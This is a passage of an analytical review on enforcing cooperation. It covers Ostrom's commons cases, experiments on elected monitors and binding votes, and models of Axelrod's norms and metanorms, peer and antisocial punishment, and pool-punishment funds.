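In a companion study of 1,541 farmers, Grossman and Baldassarri found that those who deferred to the monitor in the game also tended to cooperate more in their own organisation, where they face a similar dilemma. This makes it less likely that the experimental result was an artefact of an unfamiliar game.

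An election can raise contributions by making people more willing to obey or by picking a better person. Baldassarri and Grossman emphasise obedience, which they attribute to the monitor's legitimacy. Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, found strong evidence for better selection. In their game, players elected someone to decide everyone's contribution, so nobody had to be persuaded to obey. Groups chose leaders who made everyone contribute in full, and voted out those who didn't. But in some groups, a bare majority used the leader to exploit everyone else's contributions.

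Members can also choose an enforcer without holding an election. When Gross and colleagues let participants hand over their power to punish, cooperators who did not want to punish gave it to others willing to punish for the group's benefit. These groups sustained cooperation, while groups where everyone kept their own power did not.

How enforcers are paid may matter too. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from the punishment. Yet some of the successful communities Ostrom studied let enforcers profit from fines. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who enforced the limit on cows kept half of every fine. Törbel's cattle owners elected their officials at a yearly meeting, which may have discouraged unfair fines, but the experiment suggests that copying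 the payment without the election is risky.

### Binding votes

Monitoring and reciprocity both assume that the people harmed by a defection can respond to it, but future generations can't. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand, Nowak and colleagues designed a game around this problem. Groups of five, recruited online in the United States, took turns using a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If a group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

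When people chose for themselves, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. The pools still ran out quickly. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four had a full pool left, and by the fourth group none did. In another 20 games, each person voted for an amount and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools lasted to the end.

A simple calculation shows how much of this came from the voting rule. Suppose cooperators always choose 10 and defectors 20. Without voting, all five people must cooperate to save the pool, but with voting three are enough. If 68 per cent of people cooperate, a random group has five cooperators 15 per cent of the time and at least three 81 per cent of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, because cooperators could no longer end up with less than a greedier member of their group. At that share,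 the chance of having at least three cooperators is 99 per cent.

The vote had to bind everyone to work. In a further 20 games, three people were subject to the median of their own votes while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate longer games, and after 15 generations 84 per cent of the pools survived with full voting but only 1.5 per cent with partial voting. Peer punishment is less reliable in this setting than a binding vote. Lohse and Waichman (2020) studied a similar game in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* and found that letting members of the same generation punish one another was only partly successful.

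The players in Hauser and colleagues' experiment made their own rule, but software enforced it, perfectly and at no cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting members decide what an authority should do, but it provides little evidence about whether they can manage without one.

It also relied on a cooperative majority. In an ordinary public goods game, even selfish players should vote for everyone to contribute, because each of them gains from it. Here the benefits went entirely to later groups, so selfish players would have voted to take everything. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) tested what happens without such a majority. The researchers sorted participants by their behaviour in an earlier game, so that some groups contained only uncooperative people, and gave them an institution modelled on Ostrom's principles, with monitoring, rewards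 and punishments. When they fixed the rules and set high punishments, even the uncooperative groups generally complied and achieved high cooperation. When these groups could vote on the rules, they failed to reach high cooperation. This is the best experimental evidence against relying on members to write the rules, because groups that failed to govern themselves cooperated under rules set from outside.

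### Many local institutions or one global one

Nations face the same issue at a larger scale, where they could set up one institution for everybody or many smaller ones. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared the two options in an evolutionary model meant to represent climate agreements.

A population of 100 players forms random groups of four. Each player starts with 1 and can contribute 0.1 towards preventing a disaster. If fewer than three members of a group contribute, all four lose what they have left with probability r. Punishers contribute and also pay a tax of 0.03 towards an institution that fines defectors 0.3 each, a form of pool punishment. A local institution works in any group where at least one of the four members pays the tax. A global institution needs 25 punishers across the population,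 and then fines every defector in every group.

When the risk r was 0.2, 56.6 per cent of groups reached their target with local institutions, and 0.05 per cent did with a global one. At a risk of 0.5, the figures rose to 97.6 and 95.3 per cent, because the risk alone was then enough to make most people contribute.

The payoffs explain the difference at low risk. In a large population made up of punishers and defectors, with r = 0.2, a punisher's average lead over a defector is:

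| Share of punishers | Local institutions | Global institution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| 10% | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| 15% | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| 20% | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| 25% | +0.07 | +0.20 |

With local institutions, each additional punisher brings fines to a few more groups, and punishers are no longer at a disadvantage once they make up about 15 per cent of the population. The global institution does nothing until punishers reach 25 per cent, so they have to become that common by chance while selection works against them.

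Local institutions also decline more gradually. Once nearly everyone contributes, cooperators who don't pay the tax earn 0.03 more than punishers and start to replace them. When the share of punishers drops below 25 per cent, the global institution stops fining anyone, and defection returns everywhere. Under local institutions, even when only 15 per cent are punishers, a defector still has a 39 per cent chance of sharing a group with one. The expected fine of 0.12 is more than the 0.1 a defector saves.

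The advantage therefore comes from letting a single volunteer start an institution that works immediately. It depends on groups being small and disappears as their size approaches that of the whole population. The model also leaves out any fixed amount of resources needed to set up an institution, which would count against having 25 of them.

A bigger problem for the comparison with climate change is that each group in the model faces its own disaster. A group that meets its target is safe whatever the others do, but a country that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's. In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, Bodnar and Salathé (2012) modelled sanctioning institutions whose reach is smaller than the area that overuse affects, and found that the reach strongly affects whether the commons survives. The result of Vasconcelos and colleagues is thus better evidence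 for local governance of many separate fisheries than of one atmosphere.

A later model combines local institutions with voting. In Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, groups of eight need six contributors, and any two members who pay the tax can form an institution. Those who pay decide by majority whether to spend the money on fines or rewards. The measure of success is the risk at which half the groups reach their target, where a lower figure means that people cooperate in the face of a smaller threat:

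| Institution | Risk at which half the groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Local, fines only | 0.695 |
| Local, rewards only | 0.675 |
| Local, members vote on fines or rewards | 0.640 |

Voting helps because it lets cooperation start in groups that favour either kind of incentive. The improvement over having no institution is moderate. Unlike in the earlier model, the size of the fines depends on how much the members have paid in.

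### Axelrod on norms and laws

Axelrod saw a role for law alongside reciprocity. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), which also contains his simulation of peer punishment, lists several mechanisms that can support a norm, including law, reputation and voluntary membership of a group. Laws often strengthen norms that people already hold. In his view, the state mostly supplements private enforcement instead of replacing it.

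He argued that norms are best at preventing many small defections, which bystanders can easily punish with a complaint or a disapproving look. Laws work best against rare but large defections, because the state has the resources to investigate thoroughly and punish severely. Fishers who meet in a coffeehouse can deal with one who takes the wrong spot, but they would struggle to stop a company that arrives with a fleet of trawlers.

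This fits Ostrom's evidence better than a pure case for either self-government or the state. It also suggests that the division would fail where nobody nearby notices or cares about small defections, as may happen among strangers, because the law would then have to deal with them.

### Whether the successes are typical

The most serious objection to Ostrom's conclusions is that she drew them largely from communities that had survived. If many communities followed the same principles and collapsed early, few would have left records. Ostrom partly answered this objection by including failures, which followed fewer of the principles. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 further studies and found the principles well supported, but researchers had not chosen the communities in those studies at random either.

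Her cases were also unusually favourable. They involved between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource and generally expected to go on using it. Ostrom counted trust, a shared understanding of the resource and concern for the future among the conditions that help users to organise, and these resemble the conditions in Axelrod's and Nowak's models. It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation in such a community would have arisen without the rules.

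The experiments answer part of this objection, since researchers assigned people to most of the conditions. Fines worked better after an agreement, and elected monitors worked better than randomly chosen ones, even though the participants had not chosen to join a successful commons. But most of the groups were small, and Eriksson and Strimling's results show that letting members control the rules can be harmful when most of them don't want to cooperate.

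Ostrom's answer to the problem of size was nesting, in which small groups keep their own rules and send representatives to larger bodies. Berkes, whose fieldwork was Ostrom's source for Alanya, concluded in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages* (2002) that neither purely local nor purely higher-level management works well. Larger bodies can keep outsiders away and settle disputes between communities, which Alanya's fishers could not do by themselves. But they also bring back part of the original problem, because someone has to pay for them and keep their officials honest.

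## Can individuals enforce cooperation on one another?

A group would need no officials if its members punished defectors themselves. Hobbes thought only a common power could enforce agreements, but Ostrom found villages whose members did much of the enforcing. Nowak doubts that punishment can produce cooperation by itself. Axelrod thought it might if people also punished those who did not punish defectors, and he tested the idea in a simulation.

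### The norms game

Axelrod's norms game has 20 players, each with four opportunities to defect per generation. At each opportunity, the simulation draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that each of the other 19 players will see a defection. The player knows S before choosing whether to defect.

A strategy consists of two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight levels from 0 to 1. A player defects whenever the chance of being seen, S, is below their boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that they punish a defection they see. A defector gains 3 points (T = 3), and each of the other players loses 1 (H = −1). A player who punishes a defector loses 2 (E = −2), and the defector loses 9 (P = −9).

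Axelrod started each run with random traits, which average one-half. In such a population, a player with boldness 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7 can expect this score over one generation:

| Event | Average number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player defects | 1.1 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Someone punishes the player | 1.6 | −9 | −14.0 |
| Someone else defects | 38 | −1 | −38.0 |
| The player punishes someone | 7.8 | −2 | −15.5 |
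| Score | | | −64 |

The same player would have scored about 10 points more by never defecting and about 15 more by never punishing. Players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves in the next generation, those who score at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Three bits encode each trait, and every bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when a strategy is copied.

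Boldness falls first. Each defection gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 from every other player, which puts the defector 4 points further ahead of them. But on average, half of the other players see it, and if half of those punish it, the defector loses about 43 points, so bold players soon disappear.

Vengefulness falls next, though more slowly. When everyone's boldness is down to 1/7, a player who punishes every defection they see loses only about 1.6 points per generation by doing so. They gain almost nothing in return, because the deterrence benefits the whole group, including players who leave the punishing to others. These second-order free-riders avoid that loss and gradually take over.

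Once average vengefulness is below about 5 per cent, a player who defects at every chance expects to lose less than 4 points to punishment each time, and so does better than one who never defects. A single bold mutant can then spread through the population and bring boldness back.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two ended with little of either, and one ended with high vengefulness and very low boldness, meaning that the norm was working. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run, but five short runs with three different outcomes were weak evidence for that.

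Galan and Izquierdo later confirmed this in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). They rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed. They also proved that, if the traits can take any value, the only evolutionarily stable state is for everybody to be fully bold and nobody to punish.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, a norm of punishing people who see a defection and ignore it. Suppose Ann defects and Ben sees her but does nothing. Each of the other 18 players has the same chance S of noticing Ben's failure. Anyone who notices may punish him, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and Ben loses 9.

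In the starting population, Ben now saves 2 points by ignoring a defection but loses about 43 on average. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and this time the norm took hold in all five. He claimed that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

The result depends on the assumption that a single trait, vengefulness, sets both a player's chance of punishing a defector and its chance of punishing someone who ignored a defection (metapunishment). In the starting population, a player loses about 10 points through metapunishment for every defection it sees. A player who punished defectors but never metapunished would avoid that loss, and nobody would punish it for doing so. The model excludes such players because one trait sets both chances. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm probably could not last without this link, because players who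 obeyed it without losing points to enforce it would gain an advantage.

The link between punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them may not be realistic. Galan and Izquierdo quote an example from Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi, in which people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues for failing to complain about it. Yamagishi and Takahashi's model instead links vengefulness to cooperation, so that those who cooperate are also those who punish.

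*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports an experiment that counts against that alternative. People who contributed only under threat punished low contributors about as much as people who contributed willingly when others did. Axelrod was therefore probably right to treat boldness and vengefulness as separate traits, but the experiment did not test whether people who punish defectors also punish bystanders.

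### The same model over a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo also ran the metanorms game 1,000 times. After 100 generations, the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found. But over a million generations, with all of his original parameter values, the norm was absent most of the time.

His condition about favourable starting points also turned out to matter only in the short run. Mutation can change any bit of any player's strategy, so any population has some chance of turning into any other in one step. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a later note on the simulation, shows that the long-run share of time the population spends in each state therefore does not depend on where it began. Without mutation, a population in which everyone had the same strategy would never change, and the starting point would matter permanently.

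The norm fails because it suppresses defection too well. In the version where traits can take any value, one stable state has everyone fully vengeful and boldness at 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. Players defect only when S, the chance of being seen, is below their boldness, so the few remaining defections are hard to see, and so are failures to punish them. Ignoring a defection in this state saves a player 2 points but loses about 2.6 on average through punishment. If boldness falls slightly further, ignoring defections becomes the better choice, vengefulness declines, and boldness can eventually return.

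Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance when nobody defects, because all players then score the same however vengeful they are. Unconditional cooperators can spread among TIT FOR TAT players in the same way, leaving fewer players who retaliate.

This explains the odd finding that the norm survived in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation to defect from 3 to 10. Stable boldness rises to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent, defections become easier to see, and a player who ignores one loses about 7 points instead of 2.6. A norm that people break more often can therefore last longer, at least while the two kinds of punishment remain linked.

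Most of Galan and Izquierdo's other changes weakened the norm. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain at most 3 points from defecting in a round, but could in principle lose 3,078 to metapunishment. Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the points a player loses by metapunishing and the points the target loses, which they considered more realistic. The norm then collapsed quickly and did not recover. It also collapsed quickly when they drew pairs of players at random and copied the higher scorer of each pair.

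Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, traced much of the collapse to a detail that Axelrod had left unspecified. If nobody defects, all players have the same score and the standard deviation is zero, so every player counts as one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo copied every player twice in this case and removed half of the copies at random, which made vengefulness fluctuate widely. In one example, its average fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation. Mahmoud and colleagues copied each player once instead, and 13 per cent of their runs ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70 per cent of Galan and Izquierdo's.

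The mutation rate mattered too, but not in a simple way:

| Mutation rate per bit | Runs ending in collapse |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | about 80% (of only 10 runs) |
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.01% | none |

The way players learned also changed the result. When everyone copied the single highest scorer, the norm collapsed in the long run, because the highest scorer was often someone who had got away with not punishing. When players copied a random member of the above-average group, the norm survived in every run of a million rounds. A rule for breaking ties is enough to move the figure between 13 and 70 per cent, so neither number is an estimate for any real society. The process behind the collapse, in which enforcement weakens when there is little to enforce, is a more useful result because it doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule.

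Axelrod's players also know enough to punish someone for ignoring a defection that the punishers did not see themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues considered this unrealistic for computer networks, so they allowed metapunishment only by players who had seen the original defection. This made metapunishment rarer and the norm less secure.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that norm collapse is a reason for central authority to emerge. In a population with little boldness and little vengefulness, people recognise the threat from a few bold defectors but do not want the burden of punishing them. They could pay a levy to someone who does it for them, as settlers in the American West might have pooled their money to hire a gunfighter. The levy can be small as long as defectors are few, so it is best to set up an authority before the norm collapses. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret their results this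 way but did not simulate it. Their suggestion also assumes that people will pay the levy, which is itself a cooperation problem.

### Peer punishment among strangers

People punish more readily than the norms game predicts. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), groups played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six in which members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions declined without punishment and rose quickly with it.

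Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. A punished defector might contribute more afterwards, but this would benefit only people in later groups and not the punisher, so they called the punishment altruistic. Direct reciprocity can't explain the punishment, and neither can reputation, because the players were anonymous. Fehr and Gächter attribute it to anger and other negative emotions towards defectors. According to *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, people in several similar experiments also punished when others could not immediately observe it.

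If anger makes people willing to pay for punishment, second-order free-riding is a smaller problem in the short run than Axelrod's model implies. But the experiment does not explain why evolution or learning hasn't removed a habit that costs people money. In the laboratory, people may be reacting in ways that serve them well in everyday life, where they often meet the same people again.

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* looked for this kind of decline by repeatedly replacing the players and letting each "generation" pass on advice. When punishing was free, people punished often throughout. In one series where it cost a cent, punishing fell to zero by the fourth generation, as one would expect from the model. It then recovered, and three to seven participants chose to punish in each later generation. This is only one series, but it suggests that people can rebuild enforcement after it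 has lapsed, which is very hard for Axelrod's players.

### Punishment aimed at cooperators

Axelrod's players can punish only defectors and people who ignored a defection. Participants in experiments can punish anyone, and some of them punish cooperators.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a public goods game played by 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Some participants punished people who had contributed less than they had. Some punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which is called antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was widespread, but its extent varied greatly between groups.

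In some places participants punished almost only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* cites students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich as quickly learning to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many students paid to penalise people more generous than themselves, even though that generosity benefited everyone else in the group, including the punishers. In some groups, punishing generous members completely cancelled the effect of punishment on cooperation.

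Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was more common in countries where civic norms and the rule of law were weak. This is a problem for the idea that private enforcement can replace a state, because it worked worst where people most needed a substitute. However, data from sixteen groups of participants can't show the direction of cause. Effective courts may teach people to punish only offenders, or people who already agree on who the offenders are may find it easier to build effective courts.

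Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had identified the underlying problem in a 1992 theoretical paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If people punish everyone who departs from a custom, and everyone who fails to punish, then no individual gains by departing from it, even if the custom is useless or harmful.

Suppose that everyone in Axelrod's norms game is fully bold and nobody punishes, and then one fully vengeful player appears. Without metanorms, this player falls about 15 points behind the others in each round. With metanorms, they fall nearly 190 points behind, because they also lose points by punishing every bystander they catch failing to punish. Metanorms help protect an existing norm, but they make it much harder for a lone punisher to restore one that has collapsed.

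### Whether punishing pays

Higher contributions don't necessarily leave people better off, since punishment costs both sides money. *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) measured the net effect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its 104 participants played in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. Cooperating meant paying 1 to give the partner 2 in one version of the game and 3 in the other. Defecting meant taking 1 from the partner. In half of the sessions, participants could also pay 1 to make the partner lose 4.

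The average payoffs below follow from how often participants chose each move. A cooperative move adds 1 or 2 points to the pair's total, a defection leaves it unchanged, and a punishment subtracts 5.

| | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gains 2, no punishment | 21.2% | — | 0.21 |
| Partner gains 2, with punishment | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
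| Partner gains 3, no punishment | 43.0% | — | 0.86 |
| Partner gains 3, with punishment | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

Cooperation more than doubled in the first version, but a small number of punishments cancelled the gain in payoffs. Dreber and colleagues found that the option to punish made no significant difference to average payoffs in either version. Within each session, the people who punished most tended to earn least, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. The difference lay in how players responded to defection, not in how nice their partners were. High earners defected in return, much as TIT FOR TAT does, while low earners punished. Punishment often provoked retaliation and rarely restored cooperation.

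*When Punishment Pays* argues that this result does not generalize, because a player in a pair can already retaliate by withholding cooperation and gains nothing more by paying to punish. Punishment is useful only in larger groups, where withholding cooperation would hurt everyone. Dreber and colleagues also made punishing an alternative to cooperating, whereas in most experiments people first choose whether to contribute and then whether to punish. They consider this an advantage, because a player who punishes cannot also cooperate or defect in that round. They also let victims retaliate, which many earlier experiments did not allow.

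The objection about pairs is convincing. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) supports it with a two-player game in which some players could punish more strongly than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and also punishing them brought no further benefit. But the doubt about payoffs also applies to groups. Dreber and colleagues reviewed earlier public goods experiments and found that punishment usually lowered average earnings or left them unchanged. They knew of only one experiment that reported an increase.

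They allowed that longer games might turn out differently, and there is reason to expect this. In the public goods game with five players and r = 3, each contribution adds 2 to the group's total earnings. If a punisher pays 1 to take 3 from a defector, the group loses 4. If the defector then contributes every round, the group recovers this loss in two rounds and gains 2 in each round after that. A short game may end before many of these gains arrive, particularly if several people punish the same defector.

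In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. In the long games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not. Once members believed the threat of punishment, they seldom had to carry it out. Because the groups stayed together, the finding supports peer punishment in lasting communities but not among strangers who meet once. In the metanorms game, by contrast, a threat that nobody has to carry out decays, though 50 rounds with the same players is far too short for that kind of decay.

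### Is punishment a mechanism of its own?

Nowak left punishment off his list of five mechanisms. He accepted that it can increase cooperation, but noted that the evolutionary models of punishment published by then all relied on another mechanism, such as indirect reciprocity, group selection or network reciprocity. Dreber and colleagues, including Nowak, stated more firmly that costly punishment itself needs a mechanism to evolve. They regard it as a form of reciprocity, which is direct when you punish someone who defected against you and indirect when you punish someone who defected against others.

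Whether punishment is a separate mechanism from reciprocity is partly a matter of definition. If every response to what someone has done counts as reciprocity, then so does punishment. But this definition leaves out the practical advantage that punishment has in groups.

Nowak's factual claim is that punishing others lowers a player's own payoff, so selection removes punishers unless something compensates them. The norms game supports this, because punishment dies out in its well-mixed population, which has no families, neighbours or competing groups.

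Metanorms are a harder case because punishment itself compensates the punishers. Those who punish defectors escape punishment by others. In the version with continuous traits, the state with a working norm is evolutionarily stable in Galan and Izquierdo's sense, even though the population is well mixed. A lone punisher cannot start the norm, but TIT FOR TAT can't spread from a single player either, and Nowak still counts direct reciprocity as a mechanism because it is stable once established. Linked punishment would qualify by the same standard. The case for it is weaker, though, because its stability breaks down under mutation and drift, and holds only if people who punish defectors also punish bystanders.

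### Evidence that would decide between the views

The assumption most worth testing is that the two kinds of punishment are linked. The simulation could test this by giving players separate traits for punishing defectors and for punishing bystanders, and letting both evolve over long runs. If the norm survived under a range of copying rules and realistic payoff losses, Axelrod's case for peer enforcement would be much stronger. If it collapsed under all of them, that would support Nowak's view that something else has to sustain punishment.

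An experiment with people would need to combine features that earlier ones had separately. It would use groups instead of pairs, last at least 50 rounds, and let participants punish defectors, bystanders and cooperators, and retaliate against their punishers. It would measure earnings as well as contributions. Running it with both fixed groups and strangers would show whether the long-run gains depend on repeated dealings. If they do, punishment strengthens direct reciprocity but doesn't replace it. The experiment could also be repeated in places where antisocial punishment is common, with and without a chance to agree on rules first, to test whether an agreement can redirect punishment towards defectors. Ostrom's laboratory experiments suggest that it might, since fines did much more good after a discussion than without one.

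## Will members pay for a common enforcer?

Peer punishment is fragile because every punisher bears a cost that others can avoid. A group could share that cost by paying into a fund for fining defectors, but the fund is a public good too. It protects members who paid nothing towards it, so each member does best by letting the others pay.

Sigmund and colleagues found that players who merely copy higher earners can still end up with such a fund if it also fines those who don't pay into it and if players are free to stay out of the game.

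### Five ways to play

In their main example, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Anyone who stays out earns 1, whatever the others do. Those who take part play the public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, and each contribution goes to the other participants only. Players can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | Takes part | Contributes to the public good | Pays for punishment |
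|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Defector | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Non-participant | No | — | Nothing |
| Peer-punisher | Yes | Yes | 0.7 per defector, after the game |
| Pool-punisher | Yes | Yes | 0.7, before the game |

Every payment into the fund adds 0.7 to the fine for each defector in the group. With second-order punishment, the fund charges the same fine to everyone who didn't pay into it, including plain cooperators and peer-punishers.

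In a group of five pool-punishers, each receives 3 from the others, gives 1 to the public good and pays 0.7 into the fund. That leaves 1.3, compared with the 2 they would earn if everyone cooperated without a fund. Suppose that four players stay with this strategy and the fifth considers the alternatives:

| Fifth player's strategy | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
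| Pool-punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Plain cooperator | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Defector | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-participant | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The four payments produce a fine of 2.8, which is enough to deter defection with or without second-order punishment. But if the fund fines only defectors, a plain cooperator saves 0.7 by not paying into it and isn't fined. Others copy this, the fund runs out of money, and defectors return. With second-order punishment, a plain cooperator still saves 0.7 but is fined 2.8. This leaves them worse off than a defector, who pays the same fine but doesn't contribute to the public good.

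Second-order punishment usually raises the question of who will punish those who leave it to others. A fund avoids this regress because a single payment supports fines on both defectors and non-payers. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) make this point in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, and add that an institution that already fines defectors can probably start fining non-payers at little extra cost. Axelrod's metanorms needed a similar link between two kinds of punishment, but he had to build it into the players' characters.

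### Why players need the option to stay out

A punishment fund is hard to start, even if it would be stable once established. When everyone defects and earns nothing, a lone pool-punisher spends 1.7 and gets nothing back. In a large population of pool-punishers and defectors, the expected fine for defecting is 2.8 times the share of pool-punishers. The fine exceeds the 1.7 that a defector saves only when pool-punishers make up more than 61 per cent of the population. Below that share, defectors earn more, so copying higher earners tends to make pool-punishers rarer.

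Sigmund and colleagues find that defectors take over in the long run if participation is compulsory. Copying favours pool-punishers only when they make up more than 61 per cent of the population. Random changes of strategy can occasionally push their share above that threshold, but it doesn't stay there. This is probably because only 39 per cent of a population of pool-punishers has to switch to defection before copying favours defectors.

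The option to stay out gives pool-punishment another way to become established, as it did for the outside authority in the model of Sasaki and colleagues. Defectors, who earn nothing from one another, leave the game for the safe payoff of 1. Once everyone has left, a lone pool-punisher finds no partners and also earns 1, so the strategy is no longer at a disadvantage. Sigmund and colleagues calculate that it is then equally likely to disappear or to gain a second player. Two pool-punishers who meet earn 1.3 each, and the rest of the population copies them.

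Plain cooperators can restart the game in the same way, but defectors exploit them and the cycle repeats. If nobody uses peer punishment, pool-punishers and plain cooperators are equally likely to restart the game, so it takes two restarts on average to establish a fund. A fund with second-order punishment then lasts.

Because the players finance this fund themselves, the route works only if staying out earns them less than belonging to the fund. If staying out earned 1.5, a fund that leaves its members with 1.3 could not draw people back into the game. Peer-punishers still could, because they earn 2 when nobody defects.

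### Competition between the fund and peer punishment

Sigmund and colleagues calculated how often each strategy prevails when players always copy higher earners and very rarely change strategy at random. For a population of 100, their formulas give these long-run shares, in per cent:

| Punishment available | Plain cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Pool-punishers | Peer-punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
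| Fund that fines only defectors | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 | — |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | — |
| Peer punishment | 2 | 2 | 2 | — | 94 |
| Peer punishment and a fund that fines only defectors | 2 | 2 | 1 | under 1 | 95 |
| Peer punishment and a fund that also fines non-payers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Adding second-order punishment to peer punishment changes nothing, because peer-punishers can recognise plain cooperators, who contribute but don't punish, only when there is a defector to punish. If everybody contributes, the two strategies look the same and earn the same, so plain cooperators can spread by chance. When punishment is funded in advance, plain cooperators can be recognised even if nobody defects, because they don't pay into the fund.

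The fund prevails because peer punishment eventually breaks down, while the fund does not. The fund does not displace peer-punishers directly, because a lone pool-punisher among them spends 0.7 to prevent defections that aren't happening, and so earns less than they do. Peer punishment can take a long time to break down. Each plain cooperator who appears among 100 peer-punishers has a 1 per cent chance of taking over, and only a quarter of random changes produce a plain cooperator, so peer punishment survives about 400 random changes on average.

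Keeping the fund stable reduces its members' earnings from 2 to 1.3, or by 35 per cent, but protects them better against random behaviour. Without second-order punishment, peer punishment failed and most players stayed out when players changed strategy at random about 1 per cent of the time. With second-order punishment, cooperation survived much higher rates of random change.

### Funds among neighbours

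These results assume that any player can meet any other. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) placed plain cooperators, defectors and pool-punishers on a square lattice, where players copy only their immediate neighbours. Everyone has to take part, and the fund never fines non-payers. In a well-mixed population these conditions would destroy the fund, but on the lattice it can survive.

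Pool punishment survives because each of the three strategies beats one of the others and loses to the other. Plain cooperators replace neighbouring pool-punishers because plain cooperators don't pay into the punishment fund. Defectors then replace the plain cooperators, who have no protection once the pool-punishers near them are gone. Pool-punishers in turn replace defectors by fining them. All three strategies persist in patches that keep moving across the lattice.

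Pool-punishers take over the whole lattice only in a narrow range of conditions, where the public good is too unproductive for plain cooperators to survive. Raising the fine beyond this range makes pool-punishers rarer. Heavier fines weaken defectors, and only defectors limit the spread of plain cooperators, so more plain cooperators survive and replace pool-punishers.

The outcome also depends on the size of the population. When strategies started in random positions, one lattice of 390 by 390 players ended up with only pool-punishers. But when Szolnoki and colleagues made this all-punisher state compete with the moving patches, the patches displaced it. Getting a reliable result from a random start required a lattice of more than 1,500 by 1,500, or over two million players. We can infer little about a village from a lattice that large, because in a village the fund could take over or disappear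 by chance.

Peer-punishers are strong competitors here too. In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) found that pool-punishers survived only when peer punishment was weak. In the version where pool-punishers survived, peer punishment took a quarter as much from the payoffs of both punishers and defectors as it did in the main alternative. Under some conditions the two kinds of punishment undermined each other and defectors took over.

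Researchers disagree about whether interacting only with neighbours can replace second-order punishment. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) finds that strong pool punishment on a network makes the three strategies cycle, which prevents universal defection. But *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* describes a study by Perc in which a fund in a structured population lasted only if it also punished second-order free-riders. Interacting with neighbours can therefore sustain a fund in some models, but second-order punishment does so more reliably.

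### Do people pay into a fund?

In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi ran what Sigmund and colleagues call the first public goods experiment with punishment. Players could pay into a punishment fund before contributing to the public good. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four North Americans and compared them with the original Japanese participants. The North Americans trusted others more and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system, but the expected difference in how much the two groups paid for such a system did not appear.

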